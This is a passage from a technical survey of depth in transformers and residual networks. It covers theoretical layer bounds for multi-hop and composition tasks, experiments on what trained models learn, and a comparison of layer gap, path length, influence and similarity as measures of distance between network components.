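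The largest interactions also varied with the image. Some were common to all classes, while others tended to be shared by images that a network assigned to the same class. Averaging over many inputs can therefore hide groups of blocks that matter only for some inputs.

Yan and colleagues proved that, for smooth blocks, multiplying every update by a small number $\lambda$ shrinks interactions of order $k$ at least as fast as $\lambda^k$. This agrees with the expansion by Dherin and Munn. In the trained networks, smaller updates shifted the interactions toward lower orders, but they also changed many of the predictions, because the networks had learned to classify images with full-size updates.

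## Tasks that need several steps in sequence

Experiments on trained models show which paths those models use for particular tasks, but not whether other tasks require longer paths. For some precisely defined tasks, mathematical proofs can establish how many layers any transformer of a given size needs.

### Following a chain of pointers

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied the k-hop task, which repeats the lookup that an induction head performs. A hop starts at one token, goes back to the most recent earlier occurrence of the same token, and lands on the token right after it. The next hop starts from there. If $X_i$ is the token at position $i$, one hop leads to position

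$$\mathrm{find}(i) = \max\{\,j \le i : X_{j-1} = X_i\,\}$$

and the answer is the token reached after $k$ hops.

Take the sequence "d e c d b c a b a" and $k = 4$. From the last "a", at position 9, the hops lead to "b" at position 8, "c" at 6, "d" at 4 and "e" at 2, so the answer is "e". A transformer that took one hop per layer would need five layers, one to record which token precedes each position and four for the hops. Four layers are enough if all positions work in parallel:

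1. In layer 1, every position stores the token before it.
2. In layer 2, every position finds the latest position whose stored token matches its own, and copies that position's number and token. This is one hop.
3. In layer 3, every position attends to the position it found and copies the result stored there. Two single hops make a double hop.
4. Layer 4 does the same with the double hops, which gives four hops.

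| Position | 1 hop (layer 2) | 2 hops (layer 3) | 4 hops (layer 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (a) | 8 (b) | 6 (c) | 2 (e) |
| 8 (b) | 6 (c) | 4 (d) | none |
| 6 (c) | 4 (d) | 2 (e) | none |
| 4 (d) | 2 (e) | none | none |

Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for any number of hops $k$, with one head per layer and a width that does not grow with the length of the text. For example, 11 layers are enough for a thousand hops. Their model allows any computation within each position between attention steps, so the formula counts rounds of attention and not the work of the MLPs.

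In the example, "e" moves from position 2 to position 4 in layer 2, to position 6 in layer 3 and to position 9 in layer 4. With attention frozen, this is a path of length three, and the head in layer 1 contributes only through the keys. A short path need not mean a simple computation, because each further head on the path doubles the number of hops. A path of length 11 could carry a token across 1,024 hops.

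Small models can learn this. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with 2 to 6 layers on sequences of 100 tokens, with up to 16 hops. Four layers handled up to 4 hops, five layers up to 8, and six layers up to 16. These are the depths the formula gives for 4, 8 and 16 hops. The attention patterns also closely matched intermediate results of the kind in the table, which is better evidence of a chain of dependent steps than accuracy alone.

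### Lower bounds and the assumption behind them

The corresponding lower bound requires more conditions. Sanford and colleagues showed that depth must grow at least in proportion to $\log k$ if $k$ grows as a power of the text length $N$, up to about $\sqrt N$, and the width times the number of heads grows more slowly than $k$. Some limit on width is necessary because a very wide model could gather the whole text at one position and solve the task there with an MLP. The result does not specify the constant factor, so it does not prove that 16 hops need six layers.

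The proof also relies on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture, which concerns networks of machines that alternate between computing locally and exchanging messages, where no machine has enough memory for the whole input. Under the conjecture, these machines need a number of rounds at least proportional to $\log N$ to tell a single cycle of $N$ nodes from two cycles of $N/2$ nodes. They can simulate a transformer using a fixed number of rounds per layer, so a transformer that solved the task with too few layers would give a faster method than the conjecture allows.

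As of late 2026, the cycle conjecture had been neither proved nor refuted. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) notes that it is equivalent to the claim that some problems solvable with logarithmic memory need at least a logarithmic number of rounds. New algorithms refuted several well-known hardness assumptions in October 2026. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, lists the 3SUM conjecture and two versions of the exponential time hypothesis among them, but not the cycle conjecture. *Parallel Edge Ranking of Trees* (2026), from the same month, still calls the cycle conjecture widely believed. *Improved Massively Parallel Shortest Path Computation* (2026) mentions a way around the logarithmic barrier, but it requires geometric information that the original problem does not supply.

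One lower bound needs no conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved that a small decoder, a transformer in which each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, cannot compose $L$ functions with $L$ layers. With $L+1$ layers, it can. Each step applies a function from the prompt to the previous result and to one part of a query, and the query comes at the end:

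$$i_{\ell+1} = z_{\ell+1}(w_\ell,\, i_\ell)$$

Here $z_{\ell+1}$ is the function, $w_\ell$ the part of the query and $i_\ell$ the previous result. Doubling does not work here because the positions that hold the functions cannot attend to the query they would need. In the k-hop task, a position can follow its pointer before it is known whether the result will matter. A transformer that can attend in both directions needs only on the order of $\log L$ layers.

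The theorem applies if the product of the number of heads, the head dimension and the number of bits per value is at most $n^{2^{-4L}}$ for a prompt of $n$ tokens. For two layers and a million tokens, that limit is about 1.06. The theorem therefore shows that some tasks need one layer per step as prompts grow without limit, but it does not restrict any model of realistic size.

If a task requires a minimum number of layers, any network that performs it must also contain a chain of dependent components at least that long. If the longest chain had length $c$, the network could be rebuilt with $c$ layers by moving each component to the first layer where its inputs are ready, although the layers might have to be wider. These chains can run through queries and keys, so the paths in a frozen-attention expansion may be shorter. In a model with only the minimum number of layers, the longest chain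 must use every layer, so its length equals the number of layers it spans. Path length and layer gap can differ much only in models that are deeper than the task requires.

### What logarithmic depth allows

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that transformers can recognize regular languages and solve graph connectivity if their depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in a single reading, such as all strings with an even number of ones. Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path joins two given vertices.

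Under standard conjectures, a transformer of fixed depth cannot solve either problem for inputs of every length, even if its width grows as a power of the input length. Such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those that circuits of constant depth can solve with a moderate number of gates that each compare a weighted sum with a threshold. If the conjectures hold, the two problems are outside this class. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes proving strong lower bounds for TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem.

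The construction for graphs uses doubling again. Let $B_\ell(i,j)$ be true if a path of at most $2^\ell$ edges leads from vertex $i$ to vertex $j$. Then

$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j) \iff B_\ell(i,k)\ \text{and}\ B_\ell(k,j)\ \text{for some vertex } k$$

Each doubling takes two layers, and the whole construction takes $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 18$ layers for $n$ vertices. For strings of $n$ symbols, a similar construction takes $4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 5$ layers. These formulas also give the input sizes that a model of fixed depth could handle:

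| Layers | Longest string | Largest graph |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 64 symbols | 128 vertices |
| 80 | 262,144 symbols | 2.1 billion vertices |

Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and about 440,000 symbols, but with rounding, their formula requires 33 layers for 107 symbols and 81 for 440,000. The graph sizes are also less practical than they look, because the construction adds $n^3$ blank tokens to the input for a graph with $n$ vertices, which is about 2 million tokens for 128 vertices and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion.

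They also tested whether training finds such solutions. Their models read a sequence of rearrangements of five objects and had to output the combined rearrangement after every step, which is a hard case of recognizing a regular language. They trained models with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest length $n$ at which the best model of each depth reached 95% accuracy. The results followed

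$$\text{depth} \approx 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8$$

which gives about 23 steps for 6 layers and 310 for 24. Doubling the length took 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the theoretical construction. Width helped far less. In six-layer models, each doubling of the width added only about seven steps. This suggests that the models combined steps in parallel, although the scaling alone does not identify the method they learned.

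Merrill and Sabharwal point out that, if another standard conjecture holds, logarithmic depth is also not enough for problems such as evaluating an arbitrary logical circuit. No known method shortens the chain of steps in these problems to logarithmic length.

### Graph connectivity and the right training data

Attention can more than double its reach with each layer. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) proved that $L$ layers can solve connectivity on graphs whose diameter, the largest distance in edges between any two connected nodes, is at most $3^L$. The proof is for the Disentangled Transformer, a simplified attention-only design that appends each layer's output to the stream instead of adding it and replaces the softmax with a ReLU.

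The factor of three comes from the query, the key and the value. Suppose each node's vector lists all nodes within distance $r$. The attention score between two nodes is positive if their lists overlap, which can happen when the nodes are up to $2r$ apart. The first node then adds the second node's list, which extends another $r$, so the first node's reach grows from $r$ to $3r$. The input lists each node's neighbors, so the reach starts at 1 and grows to 3 after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three.

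Ye and colleagues also proved that for any choice of nonnegative weights, an $L$-layer model fails on some graph of diameter $3^L + 1$. They did not require nonnegative weights in training, yet two-layer models were reliable only for pairs of nodes up to 9 edges apart, and three-layer models up to 27. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit of 9 in their tests.

However, models that could represent the solution did not always learn it. Ye and colleagues trained a standard two-layer transformer on random graphs with 20 nodes. It was almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate chains of ten nodes or two separate, fully connected groups of ten. Two layers are enough for both tests because they can handle a diameter of up to 9, and the chains have a diameter of 9 while the fully connected groups have a diameter of 1.

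The analysis of the simplified model attributes the failure to a shortcut. In a random graph, nodes with many neighbors are usually connected to each other by some path, so the model can predict connectivity from the number of neighbors without tracing the path. Training graphs with a diameter above $3^L$ reinforce this shortcut because they contain connected pairs that the model cannot link step by step, while disconnected graphs penalize it.

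When Ye and colleagues removed the training graphs that exceeded the model's capacity, the standard two-layer transformer generalized to the two chains and also improved on the fully linked groups. One-layer models, which can reach a distance of 3, did best overall when trained on graphs with diameters up to 3. They failed on longer chains when the limit was 2, which removed too many graphs, and struggled to learn the method at all when it was 4.

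### Long chains in language models

A near-perfect score on a task that seems to need a long chain of steps is thus weak evidence that a model computes the chain. The same problem appears in language models. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained Google's LaMDA models to tell whether a string has an even or odd number of ones. The models were perfect on strings with 10 to 20 ones and no better than guessing outside that range. They had apparently learned to count the ones in parallel and match each total to an answer, instead of updating the answer one symbol at a time.

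Anil and colleagues also had a model predict the final value of a variable in short programs. The length of the longest chain of variables, each depending on the one before, predicted difficulty better than the number of lines did. The model could handle programs longer than any in its training data if their dependency chains were no longer than those it had seen. This fits the theory, in which depth limits the length of a dependent chain rather than the total number of operations.

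More recent tests show that trained transformers can fall far short of the theory. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained four-layer transformers on one, two and three hops. The formula of Sanford and colleagues allows four layers to reach seven hops, but these models learned only one hop reliably as the inputs grew. They had at most 65,536 training examples, which may be part of the reason. Five pretrained language models, with reasoning turned off, failed on the longest inputs even with a single hop. One hop takes only two layers, so a lack of depth cannot explain that failure, and the result does not show how many steps such models can compose.

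None of these results shows that language models use long chains on ordinary text. Attribution graphs show a few multi-step computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the tests on Llama found no shift to later layers for questions that combine more facts. Short paths may be enough for most text, or the models may compose steps in ways that these measurements miss.

### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model can also take steps in sequence by writing them down, which researchers call a chain of thought or a scratchpad. Within one pass, information only moves up through the layers, but each token the model writes re-enters at the bottom as an embedding and passes through every layer again. A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore perform up to 3,200 layers of computation in sequence. However, a token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most 17 bits back to the first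 layer, while the residual stream holds thousands of numbers.

Writing down each step makes it easy to follow a chain of pointers. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which the model looks up the first pointer, writes down where it leads, looks up the pointer there, and so on. Each lookup is short, and the text carries its result to the next one. Chen, Peng and Wu likewise show that a single layer can compose $L$ functions if it writes out $L$ steps.

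Adding layers helps more with such tasks than adding the same number of written steps. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer model needs at least $k$ written tokens for $k$ hops unless it is very wide. For 16 hops, that means at least 16 tokens with one layer, while a model with six layers needs no written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a fixed-depth transformer stays within TC⁰ if its number of written steps grows in proportion to $\log n$, whereas a transformer whose depth grows at that rate can probably solve problems outside TC⁰. But a model can write thousands of tokens for a hard problem, while its number of layers is usually fixed before training.

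Extra steps help only if the model carries them out correctly. When Anil and colleagues trained models to write out their steps, the models still failed on problems longer than those in training. But a pretrained model did much better on longer problems when the prompt included a few worked examples. In one such setup, with some additional training, the error rate per step stayed roughly constant. With a 1% error rate per step, a model would complete 16 steps without a mistake 85% of the time, and 100 steps only 37% of the time.

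## Layer gap, path length and influence compared as distances

The proofs about depth give a minimum length for some chain of components, but not the distance between two particular components. Defining that distance requires a rule for turning all the paths between them into one number. With skip connections, the shortest path is always a single step, and the longest has as many steps as the layer gap. A more informative rule must weight each path by how much influence it carries.

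### A worked example

Suppose A, B and C are components in successive layers. A change of 1 in A's output changes B's output by 0.5, and a change of 1 in B's output changes C's by 0.5. A also affects C directly, with a strength of 0.1. The path through B has strength 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the total influence of A on C is 0.35. Weighting the number of steps on each path by its strength gives the mean path length:

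$$\frac{0.1 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2}{0.35} \approx 1.71$$

If the direct link is instead −0.25, the two paths cancel exactly, so A has no net influence on C, although each path is strong by itself. Blocking B would remove the cancellation, and a change of 1 in A would then change C by −0.25. The mean path length, computed from the absolute strengths, is 1.5 and does not reflect the cancellation.

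Even without cancellation, two components can also have a short path length but little influence between them. If the only path between them is a direct link of strength 0.001, their mean path length is 1, the smallest possible value, but the earlier component barely affects the later one.

Strengths multiply along a path, whereas distances should add up. Taking the negative logarithm of the total influence $T$ turns one into the other:

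$$d(A,C) = -\ln T(A,C)$$

With the direct link at 0.1, the distance from A to C is 1.05, and the distances from A to B and from B to C are 0.69 each. The route through B is therefore 1.39 long, more than the distance from A to C. A distance should always satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct distance.

The inequality holds whenever no link is negative. The product $T(A,B)\,T(B,C)$ is the total strength of all paths from A to C that pass through B. Any other paths can only add to it, so

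$$T(A,C) \ge T(A,B)\,T(B,C) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d(A,C) \le d(A,B) + d(B,C)$$

When the direct link is −0.25, the total influence is zero, so the distance from A to C is infinite. The detour through B has length 1.39, so the triangle inequality fails.

One way around this is to use only the strongest path and ignore its sign. The triangle inequality then always holds, but the measure misses both cancellation and the combined effect of many weak paths. The candidates compare as follows:

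| Measure | A–C link of 0.1 | A–C link of −0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps on the shortest path | 1 | 1 |
| Steps on the longest path (layer gap) | 2 | 2 |
| Mean path length, in steps | 1.71 | 1.5 |
| Total influence | 0.35 | 0 |
| −ln of total influence | 1.05 | infinite |
| −ln of the strongest path | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Mean path length can violate the triangle inequality even when every link is positive. Suppose A reaches C along a weak path through B, with strength 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and along a strong path through two other components, with strength 1. The mean path length is 1 step from A to B and 1 step from B to C, but 2.99 steps from A to C.

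The logarithmic distance is negative when total influence exceeds one. For example, a direct link of strength 0.5 and a path of two links of strength 0.9 give a total influence of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.31. Rescaling the strengths of the links into each component so that they sum to one, as Ameisen and colleagues did for attribution graphs, prevents negative distances.

All the influence-based distances have a direction. Within one pass through the model, C cannot affect A, so the distance from C back to A is infinite. The distances also vary with the input, as the terms of the Jacobian do, so it matters how one averages over texts. If A's influence on C is 1 for half of all texts and 0 for the rest, the average influence is 0.5, which gives a distance of 0.69, but the average of the separate distances is infinite. Like path counts, these distances depend on whether the components are layers,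 heads or neurons.

### What the residual stream screens off

Layer index has an advantage that none of the path-based measures share. The residual stream after layer $l$, taken at all token positions, fully determines what the later layers compute from the same text. Someone who knows it learns nothing more about the later layers from the outputs of the earlier ones. The stream "screens off" the layers below it from the layers above, so the successive streams form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each item depends on the past only through the item just before it:

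$$h_1 \to h_2 \to \dots \to h_L$$

The stream at a single position isn't enough, because attention in later layers also takes information from other positions. The screening also holds only within a fixed text, because the lower layers process each new token with keys and values they computed at earlier positions.

Path length does not provide such a cut. In the worked example, B is closer to A than C is by mean path length, but B's output is not enough to predict C because the direct link from A to C bypasses B. In a whole network, direct links likewise bypass any set of blocks chosen as a boundary. An 80-layer model with one block per layer has 1,600 direct links from the first 40 layers to the last 40. The residual stream is a compact boundary because all these links pass through the same vector at each position.

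This makes layer index the right measure for dividing a network into an earlier and a later part, but not for measuring how strongly one layer influences another. Information about the text can't increase from one stream to the next, but layer 40 may still depend strongly on an output of layer 2 that layer 3 doesn't use. The scattered pairs of layers that interact in Llama are examples of such long-range effects.

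### Abstraction as information at a distance

John Wentworth's account of abstraction depends on boundaries of this kind. In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he proposes that a high-level description of part of a system keeps the information that is relevant far away and drops the rest. An astronomer who predicts the sun's path can treat other stars as points, since only their total mass and center of mass matter at such distances. If $X$ is the part to summarize and $Y$ is everything far away, a summary $f(X)$ is good enough when

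$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X))$$

A stricter version requires that interventions setting $X$ to any two values with the same summary have the same effect on everything far away. For someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles, which highway they choose and roughly when they reach it matter in Los Angeles, but the streets they take to the highway don't.

Wentworth leaves open what counts as nearby. It could mean close in space or time, or it could depend on Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that screen off one part of a system from the rest. His later Telephone Theorem uses blankets. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* states the theorem in its most precise form, in which successive blankets $M_1 \to M_2 \to \dots$ form a Markov chain. In the limit of many blankets, some summary $f_n(M_n)$ carries the whole interaction between $M_1$ and $M_n$.

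Information about $M_1$ can't increase from one blanket to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. From then on, each step preserves nearly all the information that remains. Wentworth shows that only quantities that stay the same from blanket to blanket, such as the energy of a gas in a sealed box, can carry information this well. The *Overview* cautions readers to separate what the theorem proves from looser claims about abstraction that only resemble it.

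The distance in this theorem is the number of blankets between two parts of a system. In a transformer, the stream after each layer is a blanket, so layer index is the natural choice of distance. Path length doesn't provide a sequence of blankets.

It is less clear that a network loses information in the way the theorem's interesting cases require. If every layer of a plain stack flipped a bit with 10% probability, the correlation between the original bit and its value 37 layers later would be $0.8^{37}$, or about 0.0003. But a skip connection copies the stream without noise, and some residual blocks can be undone exactly. For example, a block that computes $x + 0.5x$ turns 2 into 3, and dividing by 1.5 recovers the 2. If every block were reversible, the stream would keep all its information at every depth, and the theorem would not identify any smaller summary. A useful version for neural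 networks would have to account for which information later layers can use, not only which information is still present.

A reader of Wentworth's work objected that information can travel far in a single hop, as when someone looks up and sees a star. The same objection applies to skip connections. Wentworth replied that the light crosses many layers of space, any of which could block it, and that this seems like one hop only because each layer preserves the information almost perfectly. On that view, an output that travels from layer 2 to layer 40 along the skip connections has crossed 37 layers. This description is fair, since any of those layers could have erased the output, but it also means that a large distance need not weaken a signal.

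Wentworth tested the idea on a simulated network of 50,000 variables, each a noisy combination of its neighbors on a flat map. At most seven numbers, and probably about three, were enough to summarize the information shared by two distant neighborhoods, each containing more than 100 variables. In random graphs, where any two variables are only a few steps apart, the summaries needed ten or twelve numbers and agreed less well between different distant neighborhoods. Wentworth therefore expected the method to suit machine-learning systems only if most of their parts are far enough apart. Skip connections put all parts of a residual network within a few steps of each other, which is a reason to expect less compact summaries there. No one has shown whether that happens in trained transformers.

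### A graph distance that predicts learning

*Eigenspace Restructuring* (Xiao, 2021) uses the theory of infinitely wide networks to derive a distance defined on a convolutional network's wiring. This distance yields testable predictions about which functions the network learns, and in what order.

The graph has one node for each position in each layer, whatever the number of channels. If a node combines $d^{\alpha}$ inputs, where $d$ is the size of the network's whole input, each link into that node has length $\alpha$. To learn a function of several parts of the input, the network must combine those parts. Xiao measures how far apart they are by the total length of the smallest tree that joins them to the output.

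One of the networks in Xiao's experiments takes 256 input numbers in patches of four. Three more layers each combine four neighboring positions into one. Since $256^{1/4} = 4$, each link into these layers has length ¼, and links into the first layer have length zero. The tree for a single patch has three links of length ¼, for a total of ¾. The tree for two patches has four of these links, for a total of 1, if the patches meet one layer up, and six, for a total of 1.5, if they meet only at the last layer.

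The complexity of the function also matters. Each factor in a product of inputs adds ¼, which is the exponent for the patch size, and the sum of both parts is the learning index. A fully connected network treats the whole input as one patch, so its distances are all zero and each factor adds 1:

| Function to learn | Index, convolutional network | Index, fully connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs in one patch | 1.25 | 2 |
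| Product of two inputs in patches that meet one layer up | 1.5 | 2 |
| Product of two inputs in patches that meet at the last layer | 2 | 2 |
| Fifth-degree function of one patch | 2 | 5 |

Xiao proved that, for large inputs, a network of this kind can learn a function from about $d^r$ examples if the function's index is below $r$ but not if it is above $r$. For $d = 256$, an index of 2 corresponds to about 65,000 examples and an index of 5 to about a trillion.

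The derivation also shows why Xiao uses the smallest tree instead of an average over all of them. By the chain rule, the effect of the inputs on the output is a sum over many routes, and a route of length $s$ contributes about $d^{-s}$. As $d$ grows, the shortest route outweighs all the others. This is the strongest-path rule from the worked example, with lengths in place of logarithms. The rule holds here because Xiao assumes that the number of layers and the number of links leaving each node stay bounded, so there are too few longer routes to offset their smaller contributions. In a deep residual network there might be enough, because the number of paths doubles with each block.

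Xiao trained networks of ordinary width on a sum of eight functions, using 327,680 training examples, which put the limit at an index of about 2.28. The fully connected network learned the functions of degree one and two but none of higher degree, while the convolutional network learned even the fifth-degree function of a single patch. The order of learning mostly matched the index. One exception was the product of two distant inputs, which was learned later under ordinary training than a function with a higher index, and Xiao could not establish why.

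This is good evidence that distance along the wiring can matter more than the number of layers. In the theory, extra layers add no distance to a fully connected network, and in the tests they didn't help it much. But Xiao's distance is between parts of an input, not between components. The theory also covers networks so wide that training barely changes their internal features, and the test functions were artificial. We can't use these results to work out how far apart two attention heads are in a trained language model.

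Researchers also use "path length" for a quite different quantity. *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) represents a network as a graph whose nodes are groups of channels that exchange messages in every layer. In an ordinary layer, every group is linked to every other, so the average path length is 1. The study compared 3,942 sparser graphs using the same amount of computation and found that accuracy varied smoothly with average path length and with how clustered the links were. The best graphs gave clearly higher accuracy than the fully linked one. These paths run between groups of channels, and the study left the skip connections of its residual networks unchanged, so the result doesn't bear on the distance between layers.

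### Similarity and layer gap in language models

Gahtan, working with Ido Galil and Alex Bronstein, measured how closely the residual streams at different layers resemble one another. They ran 10,000 passages of text through each of sixteen language models and compared layers with a measure called linear CKA. It is 1 if two layers arrange the passages in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the two arrangements are unrelated. With $\rho(k)$ for the average similarity of layers that are $k$ apart, the similarity-based effective depth of a model with $L$ layers is

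$$D = \frac{L}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{L}\right)\rho(k)}$$

This formula equals one divided by the average similarity over all pairs of layers, including each layer paired with itself. If all layers are identical, the average is 1 and so is the effective depth. If all are unrelated, only the $L$ self-pairs out of $L^2$ have nonzero similarity, so the average is $1/L$ and the effective depth is $L$.

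It is now easy to see why the value stays below 2 even when every layer adds something new. Suppose all updates are equally large and unrelated to one another. The stream after layer 20 contains 20 updates, and it shares ten of them with the stream after layer 10. The similarity of the two is 10/20, and in general it is $i/j$ for layers $i < j$. With three layers, the similarities are ½, ⅓ and ⅔, the average over all nine pairs is ⅔, and the effective depth is 1.5. For $L$ layers the average is

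$$\frac{L+1}{2L}$$

which is always slightly more than ½. An effective depth just under 2 therefore means that two layers picked at random are about half alike. It is not a count of useful layers.

The same example shows that the layer gap is a poor measure of similarity. Layers 10 and 20 have a similarity of 0.5, while layers 70 and 80, with the same gap, have a similarity of 0.875. Similarity depends instead on the ratio of the two indices. The mean path length in the calculation for untrained pre-norm networks also depends on this ratio, and is close to the negative logarithm of the similarity. Both quantities depend on how much of the later stream is the earlier stream carried along unchanged.

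In real models, average similarity was mostly higher than in this idealized case:

| Model | Layers | Similarity-based effective depth | Average similarity of all pairs | Similarity of adjacent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 6 | 1.23 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 40 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 64 | 1.34 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

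Gahtan and colleagues looked for the cause of the high similarity by putting measured quantities into the idealized calculation. The measured similarity between updates explained it, but the real update sizes and the real embedding did not. In all sixteen models, the calculation using the measured similarity predicted a lower effective depth than they observed. So the updates of different layers partly repeat one another, but the streams are more varied than this repetition alone would suggest.

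A low effective depth doesn't mean that layers are wasted. The clearest evidence comes from versions of the models with random weights, which had effective depths in the same range although their layers had learned nothing. Training raised the value from about 1.1 to 1.5 in Llama 3.1 8B and lowered it from about 1.5 to 1.1 in Qwen 3.5 4B. If a low value meant that most layers were idle, training would have left fewer idle layers in Llama and more in Qwen. The measure also ignores rotations, so a layer that only rotated the stream would seem to do nothing even if the next layer depended on it.

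The results are also sensitive to unusual tokens. In many models, the vector at the first position of a text becomes far longer than the others, up to 310 times as long in Llama 3.1 8B. When Gahtan and colleagues gave all token vectors the same length before averaging them, Gemma's high value disappeared and all sixteen models were below the idealized value.

Within the Qwen 3.5 family, models with a lower effective depth per layer scored higher on a general knowledge test, with a correlation of −0.90. This is weak evidence that similarity between layers is good for a model, because there were only five models, the larger ones were mostly also deeper, and dividing by the number of layers automatically lowers the figure for deeper models.

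Similarity and layer index are both limited as distances because they describe whole streams. A component can write a vector too small to change the similarity noticeably, and another component many layers later can still depend on that vector.

### Learned links between layers

The ordinary residual stream gives every earlier output the same weight in the sum. Several newer designs learn these weights, which could show which layers a network draws on. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (Zhang, 2026) surveys these designs. ELC-BERT feeds each layer a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, and DenseFormer adds a weighted average of the current and all earlier representations after each block. Both use weights that stay fixed after training. MUDDFormer computes its weights from the input and uses separate ones for the queries, keys, values and residual stream,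 so two layers can be close for one purpose and far apart for another.

Zhang notes that ELC-BERT and DenseFormer already showed that learned weights can work better than equal ones. This suggests equal access to all earlier layers is not ideal, but it doesn't show whether networks give more weight to nearby or distant layers.

Attention Residuals, the design behind Kimi K3, has weights that are easier to interpret. As *Depth Memory* (2026) describes it, the input to layer $l$ is

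$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding and the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ come from a softmax, and each depends on how well the normalized output $v_i$ matches a query vector that layer $l$ has learned.

A weight of this kind is still not a distance. It multiplies the output at its original size, so a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 50 contributes more than a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2. The layer's own matrices may also map vectors in that direction to zero, in which case the virtual weights are zero. The meaning of a weight also depends on what it applies to, a choice that *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) treats as an open design question. If the mix is over running sums, as in DenseFormer, a large weight on layer 30 also brings in the outputs of the 29 layers below it.

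Some variants learn several sets of weights. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) uses several independent softmaxes over the earlier outputs for each input. In *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), a model with 10 billion parameters learned clearly different weights for its streams. The reported weights are averages over tokens from a few long texts, so they are weak evidence about single predictions. But they suggest that one number per pair of layers would leave out part of what the model learned.

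These designs also change which vectors screen off the early layers from the later ones. In an ordinary transformer, one vector per position is enough. With full Attention Residuals, any later layer can give its own weight to any earlier output, so the boundary after layer 40 consists of the embedding and all 40 outputs. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that the model has to keep all of these vectors in memory. The block version stores only one sum for each completed group of layers. This makes the boundary smaller and saves memory, but later layers can no longer weight the outputs within a group separately.

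Hyper-connections, a version of which gives DeepSeek-V4 its parallel streams, also have learned weights. Each block takes in a weighted mix of the streams and adds its output to them with another set of weights. Let $r_m$ be the weights with which block $m$ reads the streams, $w_l$ those with which block $l$ writes to them, and $M$ the mixing matrices. Multiplying them gives the strength of the direct link from block $l$ to block $m$:

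$$c_{l \to m} = r_m\, M_{m-1} \cdots M_{l+1}\, w_l$$

The link between two blocks is 1 for every pair in an ordinary residual network, but here it can differ from pair to pair. Suppose there is no mixing and block $l$ writes to four streams with weights (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0). A later block that reads with the same weights has a link to block $l$ of 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. If it reads with weights (0, 0.3, 0, 0.7) instead, the link is 0.09, no matter how few layers separate the two blocks.

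*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines the learned weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and four streams. A typical block effectively used about two streams. Two of the streams dominated reading at 32 of the 44 blocks in layers 0–21, and the other two dominated at 36 of the 42 blocks in layers 22–42. Blocks in the same half of the model thus tend to read from the same streams, so the direct links into them should be more alike than links into blocks from different halves. Link strengths for pairs of blocks would test this directly, but Zhao and colleagues did not compute them.

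Mixing between streams took place mostly in the first half of the network. When Zhao and colleagues removed it from layers 22–42, so that each stream carried its content forward, perplexity rose by only 1.9%, compared with 41% when they removed it from layers 0–21. The early mixing hardly needed to depend on the text, since fixing each early mixing matrix at its average value raised perplexity by just 0.2%. This part of the distance between two blocks is therefore nearly the same for every input, although the blocks' computations still vary with the input.

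The figure of two streams per block calls for the same caution as an effective depth of two, because a block's weaker links to other streams still mattered. Restricting every block to its three most heavily weighted streams, for either reading or writing, raised perplexity by at most 2.7%, but restricting every block to two raised it by 12–14%.

The pattern may also depend on the model's size or how it was trained. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on hyper-connection models with 120 and 360 million parameters, in which one stream dominated and there was little mixing. Such a model is close to an ordinary residual network, with nearly equal direct links between all its layers.
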